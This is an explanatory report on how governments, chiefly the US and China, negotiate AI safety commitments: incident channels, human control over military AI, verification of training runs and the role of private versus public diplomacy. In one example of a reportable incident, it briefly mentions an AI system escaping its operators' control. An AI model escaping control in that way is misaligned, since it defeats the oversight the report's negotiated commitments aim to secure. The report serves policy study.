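# Diplomatic strategies for securing AI safety commitments from rival states

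## What rival governments can promise about AI, and why they hold back

In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen, China, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is important, but Bessent reported it orally, and no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has published a way to verify it.

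AI safety diplomacy is the work of getting other governments to make and keep promises about AI safety. A commitment here means any statement by a government that it will or will not do something, whether spoken, written, or written and open to verification by others. The difficult cases involve rival states, meaning governments that compete for military or technological advantage and do not trust each other's word. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and China, which have each both sought commitments and been asked for them.

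A government cannot protect itself from advanced AI by regulating only its own companies. A model that a foreign laboratory builds badly or releases carelessly can cause damage across borders, and worry about a rival's progress gives each government a reason to regulate its own developers lightly. So governments talk to their rivals, criticise them, threaten them, offer them incentives, raise AI safety in international forums, and encourage scientists to meet when officials will not. Whether these efforts succeed depends a good deal on what governments ask for.

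### Kinds of commitment

The easiest promise to make is a shared principle about how AI ought to be used, because accepting one need not change anything that either government is doing. One example is Trump's announcement after Shenzhen that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Each government can also describe a shared principle in its own way. Bessent spoke of military decisions, while in the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained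 how the understanding would work in practice.

A promise to report incidents is harder to make, because a government that reports an accident admits to its rival that its systems fail, and often reveals something about what those systems can do. Under such a promise, one government warns the other about a dangerous AI event, such as a system that has escaped its operators' control, over an agreed line called an incident channel. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set one up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes, however, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

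The next promise governments can make is to exchange testing methods. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, usually before release. Two governments can trade the questions, scoring rules and laboratory practices behind such tests without showing each other their models. Some of this is harmless, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon also reveals which steps the test's designers consider dangerous, and a developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it.

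In joint or reciprocal evaluations, the two sides test actual AI systems. Either a team from both countries tests one model, or each country tests its own by an agreed procedure and shares the results. Both methods show the rival a system's real strengths and weaknesses, some of which it might exploit.

Verified limits on development or use usually require governments to give up the most. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a set quantity of computing, and neither would allow undeclared runs above that line. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with inventories of chips and ask for access where it found discrepancies. Even this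 agreement would provide only warning, since each side could keep building as long as it gave notice. Daley regards that as a weaker deal than a cap on what models can do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) judged that a ban on every military application of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but saw room for limits on specific uses.

Ranking commitments by how much they demand of a government is only a rough guide. A verified ban on some use of AI that neither military wants anyway could easily demand less than giving a rival's engineers access to one's best model. The ranking also doesn't measure benefit, though more demanding commitments tend to bring more of it, because a principle protects nobody if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

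### Why a rival refuses a deal that would help it

Arms control has been very rare, even though both sides in an arms race spend heavily to reach a balance they could have negotiated for less. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to monitoring, because inspections open enough to show that a state is complying may also threaten its security. There are other reasons, and for AI, monitoring may not always be the largest obstacle.

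The most obvious worry is cheating. Holding back is worthwhile for a government only if its rival does too, and each knows that the other would gain most by cheating alone and in secret. The same cluster of chips can run permitted research, a commercial chatbot, intelligence analysis and a forbidden training run, and these may look alike from outside, which would make cheating hard to detect.

Governments also hold back because they fear falling behind, and this fear works differently for the leader and the follower. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September 2026, CBS News reported. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. To the leader, a request for restraint from the country behind looks like an attempt to catch up. Beijing can likewise see American requests as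 attempts to stay ahead, and it has some grounds to. The US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the interview in which Bessent described the understanding on military AI, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne.

Daley argues that mutual warning suits both countries if each expects development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. But if a large enough lead in AI would give the leader a durable and decisive advantage, warning erodes that advantage. The country behind may then welcome monitoring, while the leader has no reason to take part. Nobody knows which case is true, so governments will negotiate according to what they believe.

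Exposure of secrets is a separate problem, and it affects honest governments as well as cheats. An inspector who wants to know whether a training run stayed below a threshold might ask about chip inventories, how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers, Daley notes, could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Similar disputes have helped to block agreements before. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The parties had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did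 not ban underground tests.

A government loses face when others, at home or abroad, see it give in to a rival. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, writing about political prisoners in China, cites evidence that high-profile foreign criticism has sometimes provoked a government backlash that made matters worse for the prisoner. American leaders can lose face too. VOA quotes Trump as declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and after saying so in public, he would lose some face by accepting a limit that Beijing proposed.

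### A simple acceptance condition

One line of arithmetic can hold all of these worries. It is an illustration and not a published model, and nobody has measured its terms. A government accepts a proposed commitment if

pB + S + R > C + X + F

where

- p is its belief, between 0 and 1, that the rival will comply;
- B is the value to it of the rival's restraint, which it gets only by agreeing;
- S is any side payment, such as a tariff cut;
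- R is the cost of refusing, such as sanctions or isolation;
- C is the cost of its own restraint, including any lead it gives up;
- X is the cost of being open to inspection;
- F is the face cost.

R is what a government loses by refusing a commitment, and F is what it loses by agreeing to one. They are easy to confuse because both often depend on what other people think.

Suppose B = 10, p = 0.3, C = 4, and X and F are each 1. Nothing is on offer and refusal carries no penalty, so S and R are 0. The left side is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the right side is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the government refuses, even though it would gain 10 from its rival's restraint and lose only 4 from its own. If the rival faces the same figures, both refuse a bargain that would leave each better off if both kept it.

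If holding the talks in private removes the face cost, the comparison becomes 3 against 5, and the government still refuses. If the face cost remains, changing the answer would require either a p above 0.6, twice its starting value, or side payments and penalties that together exceed 3. These numbers are invented, and with a face cost of 5 and very little else on the right-hand side, privacy alone might be enough. In real cases, it is still useful to ask how large an obstacle each tool removes.

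A country that is well ahead may value its rival's restraint less, because the rival threatens it less. If B falls to 5 and the other values stay the same, the comparison is 5 against 6 even with complete trust (p = 1), so better monitoring cannot make restraint worthwhile. Daley makes this point when he says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. B itself would have to rise, perhaps after an accident that convinced the leading country that a rival's careless work endangers it too.

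The condition omits the harm a government could suffer by complying while the other side cheats, because it treats a broken promise only as a benefit that fails to arrive. One could include that harm in C, which would then grow as trust fell. The condition also describes only one government, while an agreement needs two, each with its own figures. For example, a tariff cut that counts as S for Beijing is a cost to Washington. Finally, a government that accepts today may find in two years that the terms have shifted and that it would now gain by breaking its word.

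Diplomats do not fully control the chances of an agreement. Vaynman argues in her book on arms control that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. Governments that used to rely on an informal understanding hedge by adopting a lightly monitored agreement, while those that used to expect deception take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification. This gives some reason to expect that opportunities for agreement will arise at awkward and unplanned times.

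### What the diplomatic tools try to change

Two distinctions help in describing the tools, and both come from Myrick and Weinstein, in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, a study of an American campaign to free twenty female political prisoners. Private diplomacy is contact between officials out of public view, even if everyone knows that they met. Public diplomacy consists of statements or acts towards another government that outside audiences can see. The other distinction concerns what comes attached to the message. Expressive diplomacy only raises an issue, whereas coercive diplomacy adds a threat or a reward. (Rewards count as coercive here, which stretches the everyday meaning of the word.)

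Both private and public diplomacy can be either expressive or coercive. An ambassador who quietly asks a ministry about its rules for testing AI models is practising private, expressive diplomacy. If the ambassador adds that export licences may depend on the answer, the conversation becomes coercive. A speech condemning a rival's laboratories as reckless is public and expressive, while a speech announcing sanctions on them is public and coercive. Campaigns usually mix these approaches, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what worked. Myrick and Weinstein add that researchers cannot observe private diplomacy, so much of the scholarship deals with naming and shaming, the public condemnation of a government in order to change its conduct. Evidence on AI is likewise likely to come more from summits and speeches than from private talks.

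The table sets each tool against the term of the condition that it mainly tries to change.

| Tool | Main target | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential talks | Lower F | A government can concede without an audience |
| Public criticism | Raise R | Refusal costs reputation, though giving way in public may also raise F |
| Threats and inducements | Raise R or S | Refusal brings a penalty, or acceptance a reward |
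| International forums | Raise R, lower F | A hold-out looks isolated, and joining a group looks less like yielding to a rival |
| Unofficial dialogue | Raise p, revise B | Experts learn what the other side fears and report that some dangers are common to both |
| Joint technical work | Raise p, lower X | Engineers find tests that both sides believe and that give less away |
| Verification | Raise p | Cheating becomes easier to detect, usually at the price of a higher X |
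| Notification and reciprocal first steps | Raise p, keep C small | Small promises build a record before larger ones |

Several of these tools affect two terms at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Public criticism is the clearest case. It makes refusing more damaging for a government, but it also makes agreeing harder, because the same audience would see the government back down.

### What older cases can teach about AI

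AI diplomacy between rivals is too new to have produced much evidence, so most judgements about these tools draw on human rights, arms control and cyber diplomacy. None of these closely matches AI in every respect, and each provides useful evidence about some terms of the condition but almost none about others.

Chatham House's *Human rights diplomacy* (2023) describes its subject as interactions, mainly among states, that rest on an international system of treaties and mechanisms. One government asks another to change how it treats people at home and offers no matching change in its own conduct, so pB is roughly zero for the government under pressure. Any success must come from side payments, penalties or a lower face cost, which makes human rights cases good evidence about S, R and F but poor evidence about trust. The closest parallel in AI is a request about domestic rules, such as urging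 another government to make its companies test models before release. Human rights cases probably make AI commitments look easier to secure than they are, for two reasons. Releasing a prisoner is a single act that outsiders can see, whereas a limit on training has to hold month after month in buildings that outsiders cannot enter. Human rights diplomats can also hold a government to treaties it has signed, whereas the two presidents left their September summit with no formal AI agreement to invoke.

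Arms control is closer in structure, because each side trades its own restraint for the other's, so it is the natural place to look for evidence on p, C and X. Some of the physical facts are similar too. A large training cluster contains thousands of advanced chips and needs power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain, all of which, Daley says, help a monitor. He places such clusters between missile silos, which are big, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The strategic logic is less similar. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and a government that hopes to win an AI race outright has accepted neither. Daley treats the comparison as one of method. The nuclear record shows how to reason about inspection and doubt, but it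 gives little reason to assume that a bargain is available.

The main difficulty in cyber diplomacy is working out who did what. An intruder can act through machines in other countries or through people whom a government disowns, and the victim usually has to piece together the evidence after the attack. AI use poses much the same problem. If a model takes part in an attack, investigators may have to establish which model it was, who was running it, and whether anyone intended the result. Cyber cases are therefore a fair guide to promises about AI use and incidents, where a government can deny responsibility, sometimes truthfully. They may be too pessimistic a guide to promises about AI development, since a very large training run is easier to notice than a small team of hackers. The run becomes harder to notice if a developer splits it among several firms or countries.

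Three features of AI weaken all of these comparisons, the first being that private companies do most of the building. Governments own their missiles and can promise to remove them, but a government that promises restraint by an AI laboratory is promising someone else's behaviour. In Daley's scheme, it would need national law to bind laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of computing clusters, each with its own secrets and incentives. This adds a further doubt to p, because a rival has to judge whether the government can make its companies comply as well as whether it means what it says. American promises look doubtful on this point as long as the president opposes regulation at home, and KJZZ remarked that his talk of joint guardrails was new for him.

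AI also changes faster than treaties do. A limit on computing power works only while computing power is a decent measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same number of chips, so a training run that obeys the limit may still produce the kind of model it was meant to prevent. Reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, can gain abilities without a new training run. In terms of the condition, B shrinks while C stays the same, so an agreement that made sense when the parties signed it can stop making sense even if nobody cheats. Daley accepts monitoring training compute in the near term but expects what is monitored to change as the technology does.

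Finally, a trained model is software that can be copied, so inspectors cannot be sure they have found every copy, as they can when they count missiles and watch a crew cut them up. Detecting a violation afterward has some value when a hidden stock of weapons can still be dismantled, but it is worth much less for AI models. Daley says that a regime that discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He would therefore run the checks during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties that range from closer inspection to the loss of market access.

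## Confidential talks between governments

If a government makes an offer in public and the other side rejects it, voters, legislators and the rival all know what the government was ready to give up, and the next round of bargaining starts from there. In private, an official can ask what Beijing would do if Washington accepted some limit on training runs, and can drop the idea without having made an offer if Beijing would do nothing in return. Diplomats can put such proposals in a non-paper, an unsigned document that either side can later disown.

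Private talks also reduce the loss of face from making concessions, and they allow trades that public opposition would block. Most deals hurt somebody on each side, and the people who stand to lose cannot organise against a deal until they hear of it.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how much confidential talks can achieve. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the American attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months if Soviet missiles left Cuba, provided Moscow never presented this as part of the deal. Khrushchev publicly agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade Cuba. When Moscow then tried to record the agreement on Turkey in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned it. The United States removed its missiles from Turkey by the following April.

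The Americans kept their private promise to remove their missiles from Turkey, but if they had broken it, Khrushchev would have had no signed text to hold up. Private promises are weak mainly because a government can make them just as easily whether or not it means to keep them, and can deny them later because nobody outside the room can confirm what was said. The missile deal overcame these weaknesses because the Soviet Union could check whether the missiles had gone. A private promise about what happens inside an AI laboratory gives the other side nothing comparable to check. Secrecy also protected Kennedy but not Khrushchev, who lost face because he could not mention the concession he had won and so seemed to have retreated for very little.

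### Audience costs and the case for secrecy

Political scientists disagree about how much it matters that leaders can abandon private statements with little consequence. James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that publicity helps to make threats believable because of audience costs, the standing a leader loses at home by taking a public stand and then backing away from it. Suppose carrying out a threat would leave a leader 2 units worse off and dropping it would do no harm. The leader will drop it if the rival resists, and a rival who suspects this will resist. If dropping the threat in public would leave the leader 3 units worse off through lost standing, carrying it out becomes the better choice. Leaders who do not want to fight will therefore hesitate to make public threats, so a rival can learn something from a public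 threat that it can't learn from a private one, which any leader could make as a bluff.

Shuhei Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, pointed to the audience on the other side. A public threat makes giving way humiliating for the government that receives it, while a private threat is less believable but easier to obey. His example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over the Alaskan boundary. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let London know privately that he would draw the line by force if a joint tribunal failed to settle it. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the Americans, and London could present the result as a legal ruling. (The judge may also have thought that the Americans had the better case, so the episode illustrates the argument without proving it.)

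The acceptance condition from the previous section can show where Fearon and Kurizaki differ. Suppose a government would lose C by conceding, and a further F if it conceded in public. If it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, it loses D, and it puts the chance of that at q. With no trust, side payment or inspection involved, it concedes if

qD > C + F

where qD is the cost of refusing, R. Let C = 4, D = 10 and F = 3. The government gives in to a private threat once q passes 0.4, but to a public one only once q passes 0.7. So a private threat that it half believes (q = 0.5) works, and a public threat that it believes more firmly (q = 0.65) fails. Going public pays only if it raises q by enough to cover the extra F/D, here 0.3. If the threatened harm is enormous compared with the embarrassment, publicity looks better. If the threat is modest and the government is proud, privacy does.

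Most requests for AI commitments carry no military threat, so Fearon's argument about promises is more useful here than his argument about threats. A leader who publicly promises restraint faces a penalty if the public catches him breaking the promise. Secrecy lowers F, the loss of face, but by removing this penalty it also lowers p, the rival's belief that the promise will hold. In the previous section's example, the rival's restraint was worth 10 and F was 1, so secrecy does more harm than good if it reduces p by more than 0.1. This is one reason governments often bargain in private and then publish what they agreed.

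Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) questioned the importance of audience costs, arguing that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves and that the public cares more about whether a policy turned out well than about the leader's consistency. It is also uncertain how the idea applies to China. Jessica Weeks (2008) argued that leaders in many autocracies do face audience costs, because party or military elites can remove them. A leader whom no such group can easily remove would risk much less by breaking his word. Xi may be close to that position, which would make his public promises less informative than Fearon's theory suggests.

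### The official record from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have dealt with AI through several channels. In the table, a readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting.

| Date and place | Channel | What the governments committed to | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Dedicated AI talks between officials | Nothing specific | Separate readouts, no joint text |
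| November 2024, Lima | Biden–Xi meeting | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both readouts |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump–Xi summit | Steadier relations in general; the later AI terms do not date from here | White House fact sheet |
| September 2026, New York | Trade consultations | Washington proposed an incident channel | Press statements only |
| 25 September 2026, Washington | Trump–Xi summit | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Yes, in two separate documents |
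| 10 November 2026, New York | Speech by Bessent | No new joint promise; Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices | Yes, in American prepared remarks |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump–Xi meeting | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major military operations; by China's, AI under human control | Only the Chinese version |

The Geneva meeting was the only one of these devoted entirely to AI. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on the talks at a summit in California in November 2023. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese team. Each side spent part of the day on complaints, the Americans about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

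The Lima meeting produced the clearest commitment in the table. Both governments wrote that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is specific, and because both governments recorded it, neither has to rely on the other's memory of the conversation. Both also gave up little by agreeing. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and there was little sign that Beijing wanted to let a machine make them. Washington gained China's written agreement to the same principle.

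The Beijing summit of May 2026 added little on AI. Shortly before it, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit leads with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) attributes an agreement to improve communication about AI risks to both the May and September summits, but the dialogue and the incident channel both date from September.

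By then AI had become part of the trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met around 20 September for the eighth round of their economic consultations, where their teams discussed AI. Both governments described the talks in positive but vague terms. Bessent's assessment is in the title of CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the stock phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive". More usefully, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

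Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, so describing a dialogue in a new channel as the first suggests that the Geneva channel had lapsed. The move has some advantages, because Bessent and He outrank the officials who went to Geneva, meet often, and can exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. But they mainly handle economic issues, so a dispute over tariffs or chips can now delay talks about AI accidents.

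The presidents turned the New York proposal into an agreement a few days later. The White House published its terms late on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its own on the 26th. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incident would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

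Bessent went a little further in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was describing what the new dialogue would do once the Shenzhen meeting had advanced it. The testing exchange is therefore an American expectation, stated publicly before the presidents met, and not yet a commitment.

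### Different accounts of the same agreement

The two governments did not agree on a name for their dialogue. Washington called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) gives the Chinese name as the China–US AI dialogue. Trump wrote that Xi had "seemed to like" the new term. Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", and Mint observed that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version.

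The White House announced that it had agreed with Beijing on what to call the dialogue, but Beijing would not confirm this, even though the name makes no practical difference. Beijing's reply was polite enough for the claim to stand, and some of the press repeated it as fact, including Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. One government's account of a private conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the other agreed to, even when the other does not object.

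The Shenzhen meeting raises the same problem with much more at stake. Bessent described it on the American channel CNBC the next day, and his wording shifted during the interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses which vehicle to follow, while the last might be satisfied if a general approved an offensive and left every later choice to software. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from volny.centrum.cz, raises the question of whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike,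 and nobody in the American government has answered it.

The Chinese version is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called for human control of AI and for joint work to "prevent security risks associated with AI". The foreign ministry's readout mentioned no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

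The difference has at least three possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to a military rule that Beijing preferred not to publish. Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific rule about armies. Or the two presidents, talking through interpreters, may have come away with different ideas of what they had agreed. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is right. But Beijing published a sentence about nuclear weapons and another about military AI after the Lima meeting in 2024, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply leave such promises unpublished. The foreign ministry therefore had a precedent for publishing a wider military rule if Xi accepted one in Shenzhen.

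The Chinese military also has reason to be careful about such a rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. Requiring human involvement puts a force that hopes to win by speed at a disadvantage, unless "involvement" is defined very loosely. Liao favours clear limits, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise rely on whatever the machine recommends.

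### Public rejection and private proposals

In September 2026 the American government rejected AI controls in public while proposing an AI arrangement to China. Bessent raised the notification mechanism in New York around the 20th. On the 22nd Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the 24th, a few hours before appearing with Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also." Xi then said publicly that AI should always remain under human control. Roytburg saw this as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy did not fully match.

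In June, Bessent described China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), but three months later he was offering China a warning system.

The gap is probably narrower than it looks. An incident channel does not stop any American company from building anything, so a president can reject controls and accept a channel without contradicting himself. Private talks would also explain part of the gap if they reduce the risk of losing face. Trump had told his supporters that he would not let foreigners regulate American AI, but a Treasury secretary could explore a modest arrangement with China without the president having to argue for it first. Bessent described the proposal to reporters before the summit began, but by then the two sides had discussed it privately and neither president had to risk a public refusal.

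The same gap gives Chinese negotiators reason to doubt that Trump will stand by a proposal from Bessent. The testing exchange that Bessent described in November is more vulnerable to this doubt than the incident channel, because comparing how each country tests models before release quickly raises the question of whether such tests should be compulsory. Trump's later talk of "joint guardrails" brought his public position closer to Bessent's.

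Chinese leaders, by contrast, publicly endorse human control, safety and cooperation in general terms, which wins them credit abroad. After the Washington summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). They become reluctant when a commitment becomes specific, as happened in Shenzhen over military decisions. American negotiators may therefore find that China readily agrees to a principle but resists wording that would apply it. Chinese negotiators may get a workable detail from the US Treasury and then hear the president denounce the principle behind it.

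### The round due in November

It is hard to establish whether the next round of the dialogue took place. The White House wrote that it would happen "by November", and the Chinese foreign ministry scheduled it for November. On 24 November Caixin still described the round as set for that month, which suggests that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen five days earlier did not count as the round.

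*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that China and the US had formally confirmed the 27th as the date of their AI dialogue. It said officials were preparing the meeting under the trade consultation mechanism and had discussed the agenda and list of participants in several rounds of contact, in person and online. No public report confirms that the meeting took place.

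China usually announces such meetings, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that no meeting took place. The commerce ministry disclosed on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier, as Ng reported. On 25 November it announced the first meeting of the US-China working group on agriculture, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026). China had also announced September's AI talks within days of their taking place. Meetings between the two militaries became public in the same weeks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, lists talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

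Neither government said in the days after 27 November that officials had discussed AI that day. Silence after a meeting would have been a change from both governments' recent habits, so the round was probably delayed, though officials may have met quietly. A short delay would not mean much in itself, since the presidents expected to see each other again in Miami in mid-December. But the date of the next round was the only part of the September agreement that outsiders could easily check, and nobody can show that the two governments kept to it.

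### The European Union's human rights dialogue with China

One or two meetings are too few to judge what regular private talks achieve over time. The European Union (EU) began a confidential human rights dialogue with China in the mid-1990s. Katrin Kinzelbach's *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (2015) draws on interviews with officials to reconstruct the talks up to 2010. The dialogue is a hard case for quiet diplomacy because the Europeans had no matching restraint to offer in return.

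Chinese and EU officials normally met twice a year, once during each six-month EU presidency, and took turns hosting. Diplomats led the delegations, and ministers generally did not attend. The officials repeatedly discussed the death penalty, torture and detention without trial, among other subjects. The Europeans handed over lists of prisoners whose cases worried them, and Chinese officials sometimes supplied information about the people listed. Lawyers and academics met separately in seminars. The public learned little beyond which topics had come up.

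The dialogue had some apparent results. China signed the two main UN human rights covenants in 1997 and 1998, and in 2001 it ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. It has never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, although the Europeans kept asking. Kinzelbach concludes that the dialogue did little to improve Chinese practice. She also found that repeated rounds trained Chinese officials to answer and deflect criticism, nearly the opposite of what the Europeans intended.

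Even the two signatures are poor evidence that private talks work. European governments had for years supported resolutions criticising China at the UN Commission on Human Rights. China broke off the dialogue in 1996 after they backed another one, and resumed it in late 1997, after France, Germany and other large EU members had refused to back the next. In 1998 the EU as a whole stopped sponsoring such resolutions. So China signed the covenants at a time when it could still hope to avoid a public vote by making concessions. Once the EU stopped sponsoring resolutions, its diplomats had much less to offer in return for further concessions, but the meetings continued.

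The human rights dialogues between the EU and China continued because both sides gained from them. European ministers could tell parliaments and campaigners that they had raised human rights with Beijing, while keeping the subject separate from trade. Beijing could cite the dialogue as a sign of good faith and as a reason for others not to criticise it in public. Any government that wanted to cancel a round would have had to explain why and take the blame for ending cooperation. The EU presidency rotated every six months, so the country in the chair might not know what Chinese officials had promised the year before, which made the meetings easier to continue but harder to improve. This could happen without any cynicism, because officials usually hold a meeting when they inherit a date and last year's agenda.

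The American–Chinese AI dialogue has a better starting point in one respect, because each country could be hurt by the other's accidents and so has something to gain from the other's restraint. But the temptations are much the same as they were for the EU. Even if a meeting changes nothing, Washington can cite it as evidence that it is managing the dangers of AI without regulating its companies, and Beijing can cite it as evidence that it is a responsible power that the United States treats as an equal.

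### Holding talks and changing conduct

It helps to judge the AI talks separately from what governments did differently afterwards. The record on talks improved a great deal in 2026. The two countries went from no working AI channel to talks led by a Treasury secretary and a vice premier, and their presidents discussed AI in both September and November.

The second score is much lower. The Lima statement repeated existing American policy. The Shenzhen rule might do the same, depending on which of Bessent's versions is right. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 already required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the new rule, read loosely, would require no more than that. The incident channel would change conduct if it led either government to report an accident it would otherwise have hidden,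 but neither has announced any message sent through it. Bessent has said only that he expects an exchange of testing practices.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that neither position encourages restraint. He still saw value in dialogue because it could help each government understand the risks and build confidence between them. This is a claim about p in the acceptance condition. It is hard to test because it could be true for some time before anything visible changed, and defenders of the EU dialogue could have made the same claim after each round.

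Outsiders can at least look for the steps that usually come between talks and a change in behaviour. The two governments could publish the same sentence, as they did after Lima. They could name the offices that will run the incident channel, or define "major military operation". A ministry could issue an order to the country's forces or companies that refers to the agreement. Each step would make it harder for a government to deny later what it had accepted.

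The talks between the two militaries show how slow those steps can be. After Xi's September visit, Beijing revealed that the two sides were working on a memorandum of understanding on accident prevention. Their officers have long discussed accidents at sea and in the air, and they met twice in November. The Korea Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that work on the memorandum was nonetheless going slowly, partly because American administration officials disagreed about it.

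## Public criticism of a rival government

A government that publicly calls its rival's AI laboratories reckless hopes that the rival will change its conduct to protect its reputation. The audience that creates this pressure also makes it embarrassing for the rival to concede, a problem that private talks avoid. Criticism is easier to arrange than talks because it doesn't require the rival's participation.

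Naming and shaming is supposed to work mainly through reputation. Leaders want other governments to respect them, and sustained condemnation may also drive away investors, aid and trade. Criticism can also work indirectly, by mobilising campaigners inside the country or foreign governments that had not been paying attention. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism from human rights organisations had a powerful effect on basic rights when either domestic groups or outsiders such as other governments joined in, and a stronger effect when both did.

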